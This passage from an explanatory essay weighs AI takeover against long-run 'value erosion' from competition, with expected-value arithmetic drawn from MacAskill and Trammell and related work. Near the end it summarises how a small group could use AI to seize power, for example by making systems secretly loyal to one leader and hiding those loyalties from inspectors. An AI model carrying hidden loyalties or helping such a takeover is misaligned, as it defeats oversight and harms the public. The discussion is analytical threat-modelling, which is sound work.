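These ratios do not apply directly to amoral forces, because humanity could fall short of the best future for many other reasons, such as mistaken values. In the earlier illustration, a chosen future is worth 0.10 and a competitive one 0.04. If 30% of surviving worlds become competitive, their average value is 0.082. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.082, or 0.0164. Preventing every competitive future would add 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.082), or 0.0144. On these figures, preventing competitive futures is slightly less important than guaranteeing survival, even though closing the whole shortfall in flourishing would add about 45 times as much value as guaranteeing survival.

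In their supplement to the series, MacAskill and Trammell make a rough guess that failure to flourish is about 100 times as large a problem as failure to survive, receives perhaps 10 to 100 times less money and labour (adjusted for quality), and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two roughly cancel out, so these guesses, taken literally, would make effort on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as effort on survival. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that flourishing is at least a comparable priority, and MacAskill calls its uncertain tractability the strongest argument against his view.

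MacAskill and Trammell argue that amoral forces are neglected partly because most people already want to avoid an early death, while few would pay anything to improve how distant galaxies are used. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on how much Americans are willing to pay to reduce their own risks. At that rate, Americans together should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But MacAskill and Trammell admit that this difference in concern also makes the problem harder, because it may be easier to show people that something they already fear is likely than to make them care about something new.

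There may be another reason to work on the quality of the future. A world that comes close to destruction is probably badly run in other ways, so saving it may be worth less than saving an average world. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that their world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%. The expected value of F then falls from 10% to 1.9%, so the future they saved is worth about a fifth of what they might have supposed.

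Competition could produce such a pattern. A fierce race makes a takeover more likely, and even if people avoid one, the same rivalry may continue to erode what they value. On the other hand, MacAskill and Trammell suggest that if people can get far more intelligence from each computer, AI would be more dangerous but could also support a more valuable future. In that case, worlds that people had saved from AI could be better than average. They think the effect of competition is stronger, but accept that this is debatable.

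### Whether to start now or leave it for later

One argument for giving amoral forces priority is that the danger would remain even if alignment were solved. An honest owner with an obedient AI system may still lose to a dishonest owner with another one. In the invented example, solving alignment completely would raise the overall probability of value erosion from 27% to 30%, because more worlds would last long enough to face it. Another argument is that few people study the long-run problem. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi said that blog posts by Shulman and Christiano were almost the only discussion of whether groups could compete now and pursue their own values later, once they were safe.

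A takeover might decide the long-run future before value erosion could begin, and work on value erosion would then be wasted. This is a good reason to give that work less priority if takeover is almost certain. If the chance of takeover were 90%, the work would matter in only one world in ten, but at 10% it would still matter in nine out of ten.

A stronger reason to wait is that later generations may be better placed to act. MacAskill and Trammell argue that, for problems that come late in the development of AI, later generations would have far more AI labour to study them and would know more about which were real. Early work is more likely to prove irrelevant or have unpredictable effects. New fields also take years to build, so if AI that outperforms people at nearly everything arrives within about three years, work that starts now may come too late to affect it.

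If a year of research would achieve ten times as much later as it would now, waiting would be better unless there was more than a 90% chance that the problem would be beyond anyone's control by then. So even a substantial risk of missing the chance may not justify doing the research now rather than later.

But some work cannot wait, because its purpose is to keep the future open to change. MacAskill argues that early decisions could have permanent effects, since AI might enforce them without ageing or changing its goals. A government does not need such technology immediately. If it can secure its position for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that. He calls the point where this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks it could come well before anyone can control the distant future directly.

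Claims to territory in space could work in a similar way. MacAskill estimates that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If one country or company reached this energy first and others could not dislodge it, its temporary lead in technology might become permanent. Even if later generations understood the problem, they might be unable to change the distribution of power.

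Waiting also works only if the people who inherit the problem want to solve it. Amoral forces are unusual in that they may change the people who are supposed to correct them. Minds that competition had shaped to love constant work might be more intelligent than anyone alive today and still see no reason to restore leisure. This change might be moral progress or the loss that earlier people feared, and the successors' satisfaction would not settle which.

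The argument for deferral therefore counts more against trying to decide now what the best future looks like than against protecting people's ability to decide later. MacAskill accepts this distinction, and uses the word "viatopia" for a condition in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk is low, people with many moral views can flourish, and those making major decisions reflect on them carefully. People could try to bring about a viatopia without knowing how digital minds should live or how to use a galaxy.

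Protecting that ability would be hard without making some lasting decisions. A rule against early claims in space, for example, would help countries that expected to fall behind and hold back those that were ahead. Later generations could change a temporary rule, but the leading country would have less reason to believe its rivals would keep obeying it.

### How the threats affect one another

Competition can make misalignment more likely by encouraging developers to rush, and misuse more likely by encouraging them to release powerful systems before adding safeguards. An agreement to slow down could therefore be worthwhile even if it barely reduced the long-run risk of value erosion. Suppose that, in the invented example, an agreement removed 1% of that risk and 5% of the risk of takeover. The gain would be 0.00135 from reducing value erosion and 0.00475 from reducing takeover, or 0.0061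 in total, more than three quarters of it from takeover.

Assadi prefers promoting agreements to promoting world government partly for this reason. In the Hear This Idea interview, he said that better coordination between states would also reduce other risks, including war. Sam Clarke made a similar point in the comments on a survey he ran with colleagues. A reader had tried to use the survey's scenario probabilities to compare whole fields, such as alignment and cooperation. Clarke answered that some kinds of cooperation would probably make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely, so the scenarios could not be divided up among the fields. He recommended comparing specific plans instead.

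Progress on alignment might also help with competition, because loyal AI advisers could help rivals reach and keep agreements. But a system that served only its owner would also help that owner win.

Solving misalignment could increase the danger of misuse, partly because obedient AI systems, unlike soldiers and police officers, might never refuse an order. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group might make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, hide such loyalties from inspectors, or keep the best tools for strategy and cyberattacks to itself.

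The remedies for this can increase competition. MacAskill suggests that a government should get its military AI from several providers to make a coup harder, but those providers would then compete for its contracts. He also suggests that democracies could speed up their AI development so that autocracies do not become dominant. He warns that some of these measures could worsen an international arms race, which might bring back the pressure to cut corners on safety.

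Central control over competition has the opposite problem. It may reduce rivalry, but it gives anyone who captures the centre far more power to misuse. Suppose that a world government would lower the chance of value erosion in the invented example from 27% to 18%. Because erosion would destroy half of the future's value, this would save 0.045 of that value in expectation. If the government also created a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny that destroyed 95% of the value, it would lose 0.0475 and do slightly more harm than good. With a 4% chance of tyranny, it would do slightly more good than harm. Nobody can estimate either probability precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

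MacAskill also suggests that several countries could develop advanced AI together, which might reduce the rivalry between them without giving any one of them control. They would have to agree on who could give orders to the finished system and on how the others could stop an order they opposed. If the project had no serious competitors, a mistake in those rules would be especially dangerous, because nobody outside the project would be strong enough to resist.
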